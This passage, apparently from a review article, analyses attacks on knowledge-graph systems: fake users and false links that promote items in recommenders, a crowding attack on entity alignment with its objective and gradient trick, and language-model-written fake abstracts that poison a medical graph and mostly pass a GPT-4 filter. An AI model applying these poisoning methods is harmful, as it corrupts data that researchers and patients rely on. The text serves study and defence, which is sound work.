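A false link can affect items that the attacker did not mean to promote. Wang and colleagues treat links as two-way, so the promoted film also becomes a neighbour of the director it is falsely linked to. With one round of averaging, this changes no other film until the model is retrained. With two rounds, as on MovieLens-20M, the promoted film can also affect the director's genuine films. If KGCN samples both links and all weights are equal, the promoted film supplies a quarter of the director's average and the director supplies a quarter of each genuine film's, so the promoted film's share is about one sixteenth. Retraining could spread the change further because all items share the same relation vectors.

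Promoting an item also pushes down the items it passes, so a successful attack can lower MRR a great deal or not at all, depending on how high the item climbs. A film promoted to first place pushes down every film the user would have liked, but one promoted to tenth place leaves the top nine where they were.

Common accuracy tests may miss even a large effect from an attack. Zhang and colleagues compare each item a user liked with 50 random items the user has not rated. Last.FM has 3,846 musicians, so for a user with one test item, a promoted musician would be among the 50 only about 1.3% of the time. An operator using this test would see almost no change in accuracy, even if the musician topped every user's actual recommendations. Tracking how often each item appears in those recommendations would be a better check.

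The clearest recent figures on side effects come from recommenders that don't use a knowledge graph. In many "graph-based" recommenders, the graph contains only users, items and their interactions. In *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li et al. (2025) attacked such systems by inserting a single fake user. For 99% of the targeted users, the exposure of the promoted items reached at least 50%, while the recommender's overall performance changed by no more than about 5%. The attack includes a constraint that limits the fake user's effect on unrelated parts of the graph, so an attack without it could change overall performance more.

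In some systems, fake users also add false facts to the graph. CFKG, one of the recommenders in *KG4RecEval*, merges user interactions and item facts into one graph. A fake user's interest in a film becomes an edge in that graph, so an attacker with an ordinary account can edit part of it.

### Has anyone measured untargeted damage?

Most of these attacks promote a chosen item, and Zhao and colleagues measured untargeted damage only in link prediction. For recommendation, the available measurements come from random damage. *KG4RecEval* replaced the head, relation and tail of randomly chosen facts in the graphs of ten recommenders on four datasets, and averaged the results over five runs. With half of the facts distorted, KGCN lost 5.7% of its MRR on Last.FM, but its MRR changed by less than 0.2% on the two book datasets and the film dataset. Most of the other recommenders also kept nearly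 all their accuracy when their graphs were badly damaged.

Random distortion shows how much damage an attacker could do without planning. Deleting every real fact gives a rough limit for attacks that only delete. When Zhang and colleagues did this, leaving only a link from each item to itself, KGCN's MRR fell by no more than 5.7% on any dataset. An attacker who only deletes facts would probably struggle to do much more damage, although deleting selected facts could in principle mislead the model more than deleting them all.

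False facts have no such limit. In link prediction, the false facts that Zhao and colleagues added did more harm when they supported the same false rule. A recommender might be misled in the same way if, for example, many unrelated films were given the same false director. No published attack seems to have chosen edits to an item graph to lower overall recommendation accuracy. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* does the opposite, greatly altering a graph while keeping the recommender that uses it accurate.

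## Why do some applications keep working when their graph is scrambled?

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues altered every fact in a graph while trying to keep the application that uses it as accurate as before, and they often succeeded. They did this to study how models use facts, rather than to develop an attack. They reasoned that if a model uses facts as a person would, nonsense facts should make it less accurate.

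### Editing every fact after training

Raman and colleagues trained each model on the intact graph, froze it, edited the graph, and tested the model again. The model never learns from the altered facts, so this isn't data poisoning. It resembles someone editing a live graph that a finished application reads. The researchers tried four simple kinds of edit, each repeated until it had covered the whole graph.

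- Relation swapping picks two facts at random and exchanges their relations.
- Relation replacement gives a fact the relation that a link-prediction model rates least plausible for its two entities.
- Edge rewiring replaces a fact's tail with an entity that is not a neighbour of the head.
- Edge deletion removes facts until only ten are left.

A fifth method uses reinforcement learning to replace relations. At each step, the program picks a random entity, picks one of its facts, and chooses a new relation from a short list of the least plausible ones. It gets a reward when the frozen model's output stays accurate, so it searches for implausible facts that this particular model can still use. If accuracy stays high, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't need the original facts than if the relations had been swapped at random.

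### Measuring the change

Raman and colleagues measured changes in meaning with the aggregated triple score (ATS). A link-prediction model trained on the original graph gives each triple a plausibility s between 0 and 1, and ATS is the average over the altered graph G′:

ATS = (1 / number of triples in G′) × Σ s(h, r, t)

ATS measures how plausible the remaining facts are, but not how many remain. After all but ten facts were deleted from the CommonsenseQA graph, ATS was still 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the original graph.

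Two other measures cover structure. SD2 uses each entity's number of links. SC2D uses its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves linked. Both work out these numbers for each relation separately and average them over the relations, which gives one number per entity. If c and c′ are the lists for the original and altered graphs, then

similarity = 1 / (1 + ‖c − c′‖)

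so identical lists score 1. The distance grows with the number of entities, so small changes can look drastic in a large graph. If 10,000 entities each change by 0.1, the distance is 10 and the similarity only 0.09.

The reported SD2 values also don't match this formula. Swapping relations doesn't change how many links each entity has, and the average ignores which relation each link has. SD2 should therefore stay at 1, or close to it if duplicate links merge, but the paper reports 0.006 on CommonsenseQA. The descriptions of the edits are a better guide to how much the graphs changed.

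### Results for question answering

The tests used ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, has four. The two models, RN and MHGRN, use the language model BERT to encode the question and a candidate answer. They also encode the ConceptNet links among the concepts mentioned as a graph vector, then score the answer from the two encodings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

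| Graph used in the test | CommonsenseQA: RN | CommonsenseQA: MHGRN | OpenBookQA: RN | OpenBookQA: MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text-only model) | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Edges rewired | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| Edges deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
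| Learned replacement | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, the graph added three to four points, and every simple edit removed that gain. Only the learned policy preserved part of it, slightly more than half. The facts clearly mattered, perhaps because the questions in CommonsenseQA were built from ConceptNet. Small differences in these columns deserve little weight, though, because four of the eight results for simple edits are exactly 53.42, which is odd for averages over several runs of two different models.

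On OpenBookQA, no edit to the graph made much difference. RN scored 66.8% with either the whole graph or only ten facts, 4.8 points above the text-only model. If the model was also frozen when Raman and colleagues set the graph vector to zero, 2.8 of those points did not depend on any graph input during the test. Training with a graph may have improved how the model processes text, or the text-only model may have had unlucky runs. The other two points could come from the concept vectors, which remain when the links are removed.

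### Results for recommendation

Raman and colleagues tested two recommendation models, KGCN and RippleNet. RippleNet spreads a user's interests along the graph's links from items the user has liked. They kept only 20% of the training interactions for Last.FM and 40% for MovieLens-20M, so that the models would depend more on the graph. The table gives AUC in per cent, where 50 is equivalent to random guessing.

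| Graph used in the test | Last.FM: KGCN | Last.FM: RippleNet | MovieLens-20M: KGCN | MovieLens-20M: RippleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model without a graph) | 50.8 | 50.8 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Original | 56.0 | 56.2 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| Relations swapped | 56.0 | 56.2 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| Relations replaced | 56.0 | 56.2 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| Edges rewired | 56.0 | 53.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| Edges deleted | 51.0 | 46.0 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
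| Learned replacement | 56.0 | 56.3 | 96.5 | 97.3 |
| Random neighbours | 55.9 | 51.0 | 96.2 | 92.1 |

The Last.FM models were barely better than guessing to begin with, so MovieLens-20M is the better test. There, false relations did almost no harm to either KGCN or RippleNet. KGCN needed neighbours, but it hardly mattered which ones, whereas RippleNet needed the right ones.

The damage from deletion does not prove that the facts were useful. KGCN is trained on item vectors that include the average of their neighbours' vectors, so deleting the links gives a frozen model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Replacing the neighbours with random ones keeps the inputs in the usual range.

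### Altering the graph before training

In KG4RecEval, Zhang and colleagues altered the graph before training ten recommenders on it, so the models could adapt. In one test, they replaced all the facts with a graph of the training interactions, which the recommenders already had. Eight of the ten then did better on Amazon-Books than with the real facts.

Comparing the effects of deleting and distorting facts shows how a model uses the graph. KGRec lost 46% of its MRR on MovieLens-1M when training used no facts, but only 4% when every fact was false, so it apparently needed a graph but not a true one. CFKG showed the reverse pattern on Amazon-Books, losing 4% without facts and 13% with false ones, so false facts did more harm than missing ones. Only KGIN got steadily worse on all four datasets as the share of false facts grew, losing between 3% and 10% when every fact was distorted.

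### Does the model ignore the graph?

The simplest explanation is that the model has learned to ignore its graph. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) reports something similar for language models that receive facts along with a text. Across 12 datasets, random facts worked about as well as facts matched to the text. The OpenBookQA results also fit this explanation, but the results for CommonsenseQA and for deletion in recommenders do not.

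Accuracy alone can't show whether a model uses its graph, because two equally accurate models may get different questions right. In *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), two training runs of the same model each answered about 74% of the CommonsenseQA test questions correctly, but both were right on only 69% of them. A direct test would be to freeze one model, edit its graph, and count how many individual outputs change. If even edits designed to change particular outputs have no effect, the model ignores the graph.

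### Does it use only coarse structure?

A model might use the number and type of links without using the particular facts they express. Wang and colleagues found strong evidence for this in question answering. They pruned several graph networks and found that they could remove the concepts' initial vectors without losing accuracy, but not the types of links and concepts.

They then built a model that uses the graph only to count the links of each type between the question's concepts and each candidate answer's concepts. A small network turns these counts into a score, which the model adds to the text score. On CommonsenseQA, the text-only model RoBERTa-large scored 68.7%, the elaborate graph network of *QA-GNN* (2021) scored 73.4%, and the counting model scored 74.1%.

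Counting could explain why simple edits hurt RN and MHGRN on CommonsenseQA. Rewiring moves most links to concepts outside the question and answer, which lowers the counts much as deletion does. Swapping relations changes the link types. The learned policy may have found false relations whose counts still favoured the right answers. But counting cannot explain the results on OpenBookQA, where deletion changed nearly every count and hardly affected accuracy.

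*QA-GNN* offers some evidence of finer reasoning. On questions containing a negation, earlier graph models, including MHGRN, improved on text alone by only 0.6 points, while QA-GNN improved by 4.6. Cutting the connection between the question and the graph reduced that gain to 0.9, so QA-GNN does use its graph. It also changed its answers when the researchers changed a negation or the topic of a question, but that test changed the text and not the graph's facts, so the text side of the model could have caused the new answers.

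Testing a model on two altered graphs would show whether it uses the facts or only counts. The first graph would swap concepts between links, making the facts false but leaving each answer's counts unchanged. The second would contain only true facts but omit enough of them to change the counts. A model that only counts should do well on the first graph and badly on the second.

### Do the other inputs suffice?

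A graph may add little because the text or the users' interactions already contain most of the useful information. Question-answering results support this. With BERT as the text model, adding the graph raised RN's score by 3.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 4.8 on OpenBookQA. With the stronger RoBERTa-large, Wang and colleagues report a gain of only 0.4 points on each.

*Are we really making much progress?* (Lv, Ding and colleagues, 2021) traced much of the accuracy of KGAT, a graph-based recommender, to its starting vectors, which come from a model already trained on user-item interactions. A simplified KGAT with the same vectors did as well or better. Zhang and colleagues generally found that altering the graph had the smallest effect on MovieLens-1M, which has about 95 interactions per user, compared with 11 for Last.FM.

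A model can also get the same facts both from the links along which it combines information from neighbours and from its loss function. *Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?* (2022) describes link-prediction models that use random links for the first but keep the true facts in the loss function. They did about as well as models that used the true links for both. An experimenter has to scramble each one separately to find out which matters.

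Reducing the other inputs gradually would test this explanation, because scrambling should do more harm as they become scarcer. Zhang and colleagues did this by limiting some users to one, three or five training interactions. When these users had three interactions and every fact was distorted, CFKG's MRR for them fell by 25% on Amazon-Books, about twice its fall for ordinary users. Other results were erratic. For example, KGCN's MRR on Last.FM rose by 150% in the same test. The limited users came from a random tenth of those with more than 25 interactions, and Last.FM has only 21,173 interactions, so that dataset had at most 81 of them.

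The number of interactions may also be the wrong thing to vary. Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do All Nodes Benefit Equally from Knowledge Graphs?* that a user with many interactions may still be hard to predict if they follow no clear pattern. Their recommender slightly perturbs the vectors it learns from interactions and relies more on the graph for users and items whose vectors prove unstable. If the graph in such a system were scrambled, average accuracy could stay steady while the people who depend most on the graph get worse recommendations.

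### Does the test need the facts?

Sometimes the test is too easy. Chan, Xu and Long (2021) note in *SalKG* that a graph, or parts of it, may be useless for a given question. They trained models to predict when the graph would help, which raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by up to 2.76 points. In Zhang and colleagues' recommendation tests, popularity alone may often be enough to tell a liked item from the 50 random ones.

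A faulty test can hide a model's weakness. Lv and colleagues found that the graph network MAGNN processed true and false links in separate batches, and a normalisation step let it distinguish the batches. Shuffling true and false links together lowered its AUC on a Last.fm dataset from 98.91 to 71.49.

Matched pairs of test cases would show whether a model can use a fact when it has to. For example, an experimenter could invent a musician, describe her in the graph as a jazz pianist in one version and a punk drummer in the other, and ask which instrument she plays, keeping everything else the same. A model that uses the fact should change its answer, while a model that relies on anything else can be right in at most one version of each pair. If a model fails these pairs, an easy test set cannot fully explain its stability on ordinary questions.

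More than one explanation can apply to the same system. For instance, RippleNet seems to use the graph's links but not its relations, and on MovieLens-20M the interactions alone give an AUC above 91%.

### Robustness and indifference

A model can keep its accuracy when a small share of the graph is false, either because it is robust, using the true facts despite some false ones, or because it would do as well without the true facts. Only the second explanation can account for stable accuracy when the whole graph is false, because no true facts remain to outweigh the false ones. Such a model may still need links of some kind, as KGCN does.

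Raman and colleagues suggest that their results may also show robustness to noisy data. The best evidence for that would be a model that gets worse without the graph but tolerates a moderate number of errors. MHGRN on CommonsenseQA comes closest. Its accuracy fell to the text-only level after about 60% of the relations had been replaced with implausible ones, but when relations were swapped at random, it fell that far only after all of them had been swapped.

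The difference matters for security because an application that keeps working with a scrambled graph gives no sign that someone has altered the graph, and another program may depend on the same graph's facts. If the graph adds nothing to accuracy, the operator could remove it from the application to eliminate one way to attack the system.

### False explanations from a working model

Some question-answering systems and recommenders use a graph to explain their output as well as to improve its accuracy. They weight paths or links and present the highest-weighted ones as reasons. If the relations are false, these reasons can be false even when the output is good. For example, one question concerned a man who chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. MHGRN's top path for "handwritten" linked it to "print" as its opposite in the original graph, but with the relation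 "does not desire" in the altered one.

Raman and colleagues asked three people to rate the readability and usability of such paths for 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. A path is readable if it makes sense and usable if it is relevant to the question and answer. Both scales run from 0 to 1.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA: readability | CommonsenseQA: usability | OpenBookQA: readability | OpenBookQA: usability |
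|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Learned replacement | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Only readability on OpenBookQA fell clearly. The raters found even the original paths nearly useless, so there were few good explanations for scrambling to damage. They also agreed only slightly with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the small differences mean little.

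Attacks may pose a greater risk to the recommenders' explanations than to their recommendations, though nobody rated the explanations. Swapping relations changed AUC by no more than 0.01 percentage points, so a recommender could keep suggesting suitable films while giving a false reason, such as naming an actor as the director. Altering every relation in a public graph would be hard to hide. An attacker who cared only about explanations could instead edit the few facts that appear in them, but Raman and colleagues did not test this.

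### Why targeted attacks still succeed

A recommender that tolerates random damage can still be easy to manipulate, because its ranking depends on differences between items. Suppose three films score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 before the graph's contribution. If scrambling gives each film random neighbours that add about 0.1 to its score, the order stays the same. If an attacker instead links only the third film to neighbours that add 0.6, its score rises to 0.8 and it ranks first.

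Zhang and colleagues distinguish their random distortion from carefully crafted false knowledge. Wu and colleagues, for example, edited the graph to raise chosen items in recommendation lists, which would be impossible if the recommenders ignored the graph. ROAR also forced chosen answers to multi-step queries while barely affecting other queries.

Link prediction differs from these applications because standard embedding models have no text or user interactions to compensate for a damaged graph. This helps explain why Bhardwaj and colleagues could do so much damage to DistMult on WN18RR by deleting a single well-chosen triple per target. The same deletion might have no effect on a recommender with plenty of interactions, but testing this would require edits chosen to harm that recommender, not just random scrambling.

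## What do attacks do to entity alignment and drug ranking?

Entity alignment and drug ranking usually have less information to work with besides the graph than the applications Raman and colleagues tested. Entity alignment finds the entries in two graphs that stand for the same thing, such as the entries for Ulm in the Chinese and English versions of DBpedia, so that an operator can merge the graphs. Drug ranking is link prediction on a medical graph. Given a disease, the model sorts every drug in the graph by how plausible it is as a treatment.

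### Matching entities from known pairs

An alignment program, or aligner, starts from seed pairs, which are entities that someone has already matched. It then learns vectors for both graphs together. If a is a vector from the first graph and b a vector from the second, the basic loss function given by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack against Cross-lingual Knowledge Graph Alignment*, is

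loss = −Σ log σ(a · b) over seed pairs + Σ log σ(a · b) over non-matching pairs

Reducing this loss makes the product a · b large for seed pairs and small for other pairs. The aligner matches a new entity to the entity in the other graph that gives the largest product.

This works for entities outside the seed pairs because many aligners are graph neural networks, which compute an entity's vector from its neighbours. If Germany, the Danube and Einstein are all seed pairs, the aligner computes the vectors for the Chinese and English entries for Ulm from nearly the same neighbouring vectors, so the two come out similar.

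If the operator merges the graphs automatically, a wrong match attaches one entity's facts to another. *HELEA* (Jang, Kim and Ko, 2026) gives the example of *Romeo and Juliet*, which is the name of a play, a film and a ballet. Merging the film with the play would attach the film's director to Shakespeare's play.

### Why crowding causes mismatches

Zhang and colleagues edit the links in both graphs to move entities into dense regions, where many entities have similar links and therefore similar vectors. Suppose each vector is a single number and the aligner picks the nearest candidate. Because training is imperfect, the Chinese entry for Ulm lies at 0 and the English one at 0.2. The next English entity lies at 1, so the aligner matches Ulm correctly. Suppose the attack then moves both entries by 5, into a region where English entities lie 0.1 apart. The two entries are still 0.2 apart, but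 several other English entities are now closer to the Chinese entry, so the aligner picks one of those instead. Each entity moved into the region also becomes a wrong candidate for the entities already there, so mismatches can spread to entities whose links the attacker never changed.

The attacker chooses the edits by maximising

alignment loss on the seed pairs + density around each entity of the pair

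The first term pushes matching entities apart, and the second pushes them into dense regions. To measure density, Zhang and colleagues represent each entity as a row of 0s and 1s showing which other entities it links to. The density around a row x is the average of K(x − Aᵢ) over all entities i, where Aᵢ is the row of entity i and K is largest when the two rows are the same. The attacker then calculates how each possible link would change the objective, and adds or removes the links that help the attack most, up to a limit ε for each entity.

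On well-trained seed pairs, these calculations give the attacker almost no signal about which links matter. The gradient of log σ(a · b) contains the factor 1 − σ(a · b), which is only 0.0025 when the product is 6. Zhang and colleagues fix this by rescaling the vectors. Halving both vectors reduces the product to 1.5 and raises the factor to 0.18. Even allowing for the shorter vectors, the gradient becomes about 18 times stronger. The order of the candidates stays the same because every product shrinks by the same factor.

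The attacker needs access to the aligner's gradients or to a surrogate model that resembles the aligner. The formulas determine only which entities to link, so someone editing a real graph would still have to choose a relation that makes each new link a plausible triple.

### Accuracy before and after

The tests used three pairs of DBpedia graphs with 15,000 known matches each, 30% for training and the rest for testing. AttrGNN and RNM are ordinary aligners, while REA tries to detect false seed pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared their crowding attack with seven others they adapted from work on text, networks and knowledge graphs. Every attack changed 5% of the links. Each cell gives Hits@1 percentages on the clean graphs, after the most damaging adapted attack, and after the crowding attack.

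| Graphs | AttrGNN | RNM | REA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 79.6 / 56.2 / 49.7 | 84.1 / 62.8 / 52.5 | 79.2 / 63.5 / 53.8 |
| Japanese–English | 78.3 / 64.3 / 57.9 | 87.2 / 69.1 / 61.8 | 79.9 / 66.9 / 62.1 |
| French–English | 91.9 / 70.4 / 64.3 | 93.8 / 74.4 / 64.4 | 81.2 / 69.5 / 68.1 |

The crowding attack lowered the aligners' scores by 13 to 32 percentage points. REA's score fell the least on all three pairs of graphs, even though REA looks for errors in the seed pairs and this attack edits links within each graph. Of the adapted attacks, the learned relation replacement of Raman and colleagues harmed AttrGNN most on the Chinese–English graphs, although it was meant to keep applications accurate. This suggests that the aligners depend on their graphs far more than the recommenders did.

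The budget is large, since 5% of the links in the Chinese and English graphs is about 19,600 edits. AttrGNN made roughly 3,100 more wrong matches among the 10,500 test pairs, or about one extra mistake for every six edits.

There is no control with random edits, so it is hard to say how much of the damage comes from crowding. On the French–English graphs, even the least harmful adapted attack lowered RNM's Hits@1 from 93.8% to 81.4%, more than a third of the drop the crowding attack caused. Variants of the crowding attack without the density term or the rescaling generally did less damage than the full version, which is better evidence that both parts help. The tables also contain at least one error. They list AttrGNN's clean MRR on the French–English graphs as 0.91, below its Hits@1 of 0.919, which is impossible because every correct first place adds 1 to the sum of reciprocal ranks.

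Zhang and colleagues describe the edits as unnoticeable. They recommend two or three per entity, just below the average number of links, which they put at 2.3 to 2.9. Those averages count each triple once, although each triple involves two entities. An average entity appears in about five triples, so the attack would change around half of its links. Many entities have fewer, and the edits could replace nearly everything the graph contains about them. The experiments did not test whether a person or a program would notice the edits.

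### Newer aligners and noisy data

No attack published in 2025 or 2026 seems to target entity alignment in knowledge graphs specifically. *Adversarial Attack Detection and Defense in Graph Alignment and Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, 2025), a dissertation by the first author of the 2021 paper, presents the same attack again and adds a defence that tries to undo harmful edits before alignment begins. The defence tests it lists use two networks called AS and SNS, not the DBpedia graphs.

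Most recent work deals with accidental errors rather than attacks. Some of these errors come from the aligner itself. Because seed pairs are scarce, many systems add their most confident matches to the training data. *SE-GNN* (2025) describes how wrong matches are then treated as correct and distort the vectors, and presents a way to correct this. Yoon, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Robust Cross-Lingual Entity Alignment via Neighbor Triple Matching*, do without labelled pairs by comparing the texts of entities, relations and neighbouring triples. An attacker would then have no seed pairs to target, but could still edit the triples.

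Other aligners also use images and descriptions. In *Learning with Dual-level Noisy Correspondence for Multi-modal Entity Alignment*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them with false seed pairs, attributes attached to the wrong entities, and corrupted images and text. The table gives Hits@1 in per cent, averaged over five datasets, for three existing aligners and their own, RULE. Each cell gives results for 0%, 20% and 50% added noise, in that order.

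| Aligner | Without entity names | With entity names |
|---|---|---|
| EVA | 51.2 / 34.9 / 10.0 | 92.1 / 62.0 / 10.8 |
| MCLEA | 61.3 / 54.0 / 41.1 | 95.5 / 92.5 / 84.3 |
| MEAformer | 67.0 / 64.0 / 54.0 | 97.0 / 95.7 / 94.7 |
| RULE | 73.8 / 70.6 / 64.3 | 98.8 / 98.5 / 97.9 |

Li and colleagues estimate that more than half of the correspondences in two of the datasets are already wrong, so even the figures for 0% added noise don't come from clean data. RULE scores each pair's reliability, then ignores or softens the training labels of suspect pairs. This robust training accounts for most of its advantage. On one dataset with 50% noise and no names, Hits@1 fell from 58.2% to 31.6% without it, but only to 56.5% without a final check by a large vision-language model.

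RULE might not recognise a crowding attack. Its reliability score is the average of two numbers, the similarity of the given pair and 1 − u, where u is the uncertainty:

u = 1 / (1 + average evidence over all candidates)

The evidence for a candidate grows with its similarity to the entity, so an entity surrounded by similar candidates gets a lower uncertainty and its pair looks more reliable. An attack that moves both members of a pair together can also keep their similarity high. Li and colleagues did not add false links between entities, so their results don't show whether this happens.

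*Knowing When to Trust Images* (2026) applies a similar idea to pictures and tests several aligners with increasing amounts of visual noise. With 20% of the known pairs used for training, its own aligner improved Hits@1 over the next best aligner by 11.1% to 30.6% on one pair of graphs and by 0.1% to 20.0% on another.

Names can make an aligner look more robust than it is. Jang and colleagues found that names are identical in 82% of the matching pairs in a standard DBpedia–Wikidata test and 99.9% of those in a DBpedia–YAGO test. An aligner that only compared names could ignore any number of false links and still score well. Jang and colleagues therefore added 15,000 pairs of different things with the same name. BERT-INT, an aligner that scored 99.4% on the original DBpedia–Wikidata test, had an F1 score of 0.688 on the new one. Answering "match" every time gives 0.662.

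Their own system, HELEA, had an F1 score of 0.967. It turns each entity's name and direct triples into a text embedding, finds the ten closest candidates, and has a language model compare them. The language model needs those triples to tell the play from the film, so false triples could mislead it too. The new test covers real entities that share a name, but not false triples planted by an attacker.

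### From a medical paper to a link

Attacks on alignment start with a finished graph, but the attack in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), starts earlier, with the papers from which software builds a medical graph. They built a graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes from the abstracts of 3,818,528 papers.

1. A program marks the names of drugs, diseases and genes in each sentence.
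2. A grammar parser finds the shortest chain of words that connects two of the names.
3. A lookup table converts that chain into a relation, such as "treatment".
4. If different sentences give different relations for the same two entities, the most frequent relation wins.

None of these steps checks whether a claim is true or how good the study behind it was. The vote in the last step gives some protection to well-studied pairs, because many genuine sentences can outvote a false one. But if no other paper connects a drug and a disease, a single false sentence is enough to decide the vote.

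Yang and colleagues tested the extraction step alone by feeding four extraction programs crude false abstracts for 2,000 unconnected drug–disease pairs. Each program recorded a false link for at least 30% of the pairs. Even incoherent text produced false links for at least 20%. Wen and colleagues also distorted graphs built by language models, using small changes to the source text.

### How far one document moved a drug

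In the next test, Yang and colleagues skipped the text and added one false link directly between a drug and a disease. They then retrained the model and ranked all the drugs for that disease. With three embedding models, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, 48.2% of the promoted drugs came first and 64.3% reached the top ten, compared with 0.3% and 1.9% before. ConvE was the least affected, which they attribute to the parameters it shares across the whole graph, since one link can hardly change them.

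Part of this jump is memorisation, because the model is ranking a fact it was trained on. A standard link-prediction test would exclude known facts, but a scientist searching for any drug connected with a disease has no reason to do so. A scientist looking only for new uses for old drugs would exclude them, which would also remove the false link from the results.

The full attack adds a document instead of a link. The program, Scorpius, first selects a false link that should raise the drug's rank and that an embedding model scores as plausible. The link can be to another entity near the drug or the disease, so excluding known drug–disease links would not always stop the attack. Language models then write an abstract stating the link, and Yang and colleagues rebuild the graph with that abstract among the 3.8 million real ones. A single abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top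 1,000 into the top ten.

Adding a link directly should work at least as well as adding a document, so the 71.3% and the earlier 64.3% probably cover different sets of pairs. The 71.3% seems to describe drugs that started in the top 1,000, which is already the top 6% of the list.

Yang and colleagues also tried to promote a drug for all diseases at once. For this they ranked drugs by PageRank, which measures an entity's importance by the links that point to it:

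PR(v) = (1 − λ) / |V| + λ Σ PR(u) / O(u)

Here |V| is the number of entities, λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, the sum covers every entity u that links to v, and O(u) is the number of links that leave u. A drug gains most from a link that comes from an important entity with few other outgoing links. The ranks improved as Yang and colleagues added links, then levelled off after about ten. Four of the ten drugs that gained most needed only four links to reach the top ten. A single abstract was much less effective here than for a single disease.

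### What the filters caught

Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of filter. The first removes links that look implausible. At low and medium strictness, the promoted drugs still rose substantially. The highest strictness greatly weakened the attack, but it also removed many true links and made the rankings worse. Xi and colleagues found the same trade-off when they filtered facts to stop ROAR, which also selects plausible false facts.

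In the second filter, GPT-4 read the abstracts, and 78.2% of the false ones passed even its strict setting. Human readers also found them hard to distinguish from real abstracts. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may detect such text better or write it more convincingly, so this figure is weak evidence of how many would pass today.

The choice of graph made more difference. Larger graphs with more kinds of entities were harder to poison, although the attack still worked on one with 120,000 entities when the link filter was at its low setting. Rare and newly added drugs were easier to promote than common ones. A graph built from preprints was also more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the quality of the papers. However, the two graphs were equal only in number of entities. The preprints came from a single year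 and the peer-reviewed papers from the much larger Medline collection, so the preprint graph probably had fewer links per entity, which alone would make it easier to poison.

### Shared geometry and thin evidence

The two attacks exploit different weaknesses. An alignment model compares an entity with all the entities in the other graph, so a correct match depends on the positions of all the other candidates in the embedding space. An entity with many true links can still be matched incorrectly if many other entities have similar links. More facts help only if they distinguish the entity from similar ones.

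Drug ranking is vulnerable because the graph can lack evidence about a particular drug-disease pair. The main tests promoted the 80 most frequently mentioned drugs, each for five randomly chosen diseases. Thousands of papers mentioned these drugs, but few or none would have linked a given drug to a random disease. For most of these pairs, therefore, the graph has no genuine fact about the pair to counter the false link, although the drug's other links still influence its vector somewhat.

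This difference also affects how easy the damage is to detect. If an attack lowers an aligner's Hits@1 by 20 points, the operator should be able to see the drop by testing held-out known pairs after each update. The same kind of test would miss attacks on chosen facts, such as a false link about one drug.

### When graphs rebuild themselves

Yang and colleagues assume the operator routinely updates the graph with new papers. The next update therefore extracts the link from a false abstract, and the next round of training builds it into the vectors, without further action by the attacker. If the graph records which paper each link came from, an operator who discovers the fraud can delete the paper's links and retrain. Without that record, the false link stays in the graph even after a journal or preprint server withdraws the paper.

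Alignment errors are harder to undo. Once the software merges two entities, their facts are mixed, and a system that learns from its own matches will train on the mistake in the next round. Deleting the attacker's edits does not separate the entities. An operator would need to keep the unmerged graphs and repeat the alignment from the last set of pairs that people had checked.

### Between a ranking and a decision

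Yang and colleagues measured only drug rankings. Researchers investigating a highly ranked drug would normally read the evidence and run laboratory experiments, and the drug would have to pass clinical trials before regulators approved it for a new use. A false link is therefore more likely to waste time and money than to affect a patient through this route. Reading the evidence is the weakest of these checks, because people found the false abstracts hard to recognise. A researcher would do better to look for independent studies that report the same effect than to judge whether the abstract reads well.

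A tool that gives the ranking directly to a doctor skips most of these checks. The drug may already be on the market, and a doctor can often prescribe it for another disease without a new trial. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that health systems check where retrieved content comes from, add several layers of safeguards around high-risk content, and not treat benchmark scores as the main evidence of safety.

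Some systems use a medical graph as one of those safeguards. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned a language model's training data and checked its output against a biomedical knowledge graph, which caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. If software had built that graph from the same literature, one false paper could introduce the same error into both the model and the graph. The graph is a useful safeguard only if its facts come from a separate source or people have reviewed them.

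Alignment usually has no equivalent of a laboratory test. Nobody can review every match between two graphs with tens of thousands of entities each, so a curator might check only those where the best candidate scores slightly higher than the second. A crowding attack would produce thousands of such cases, which might alert the curator but would also make the review much slower.

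## Which defences have been shown to help?

An operator who can't keep every false triple out of a graph can still limit what a model learns from the false triples that remain. Researchers have tried making the training labels less certain, giving doubtful triples less weight, and removing them before training. Nearly all of their tests use random errors, which are easier to handle than false triples an attacker has chosen carefully.

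### Softer labels

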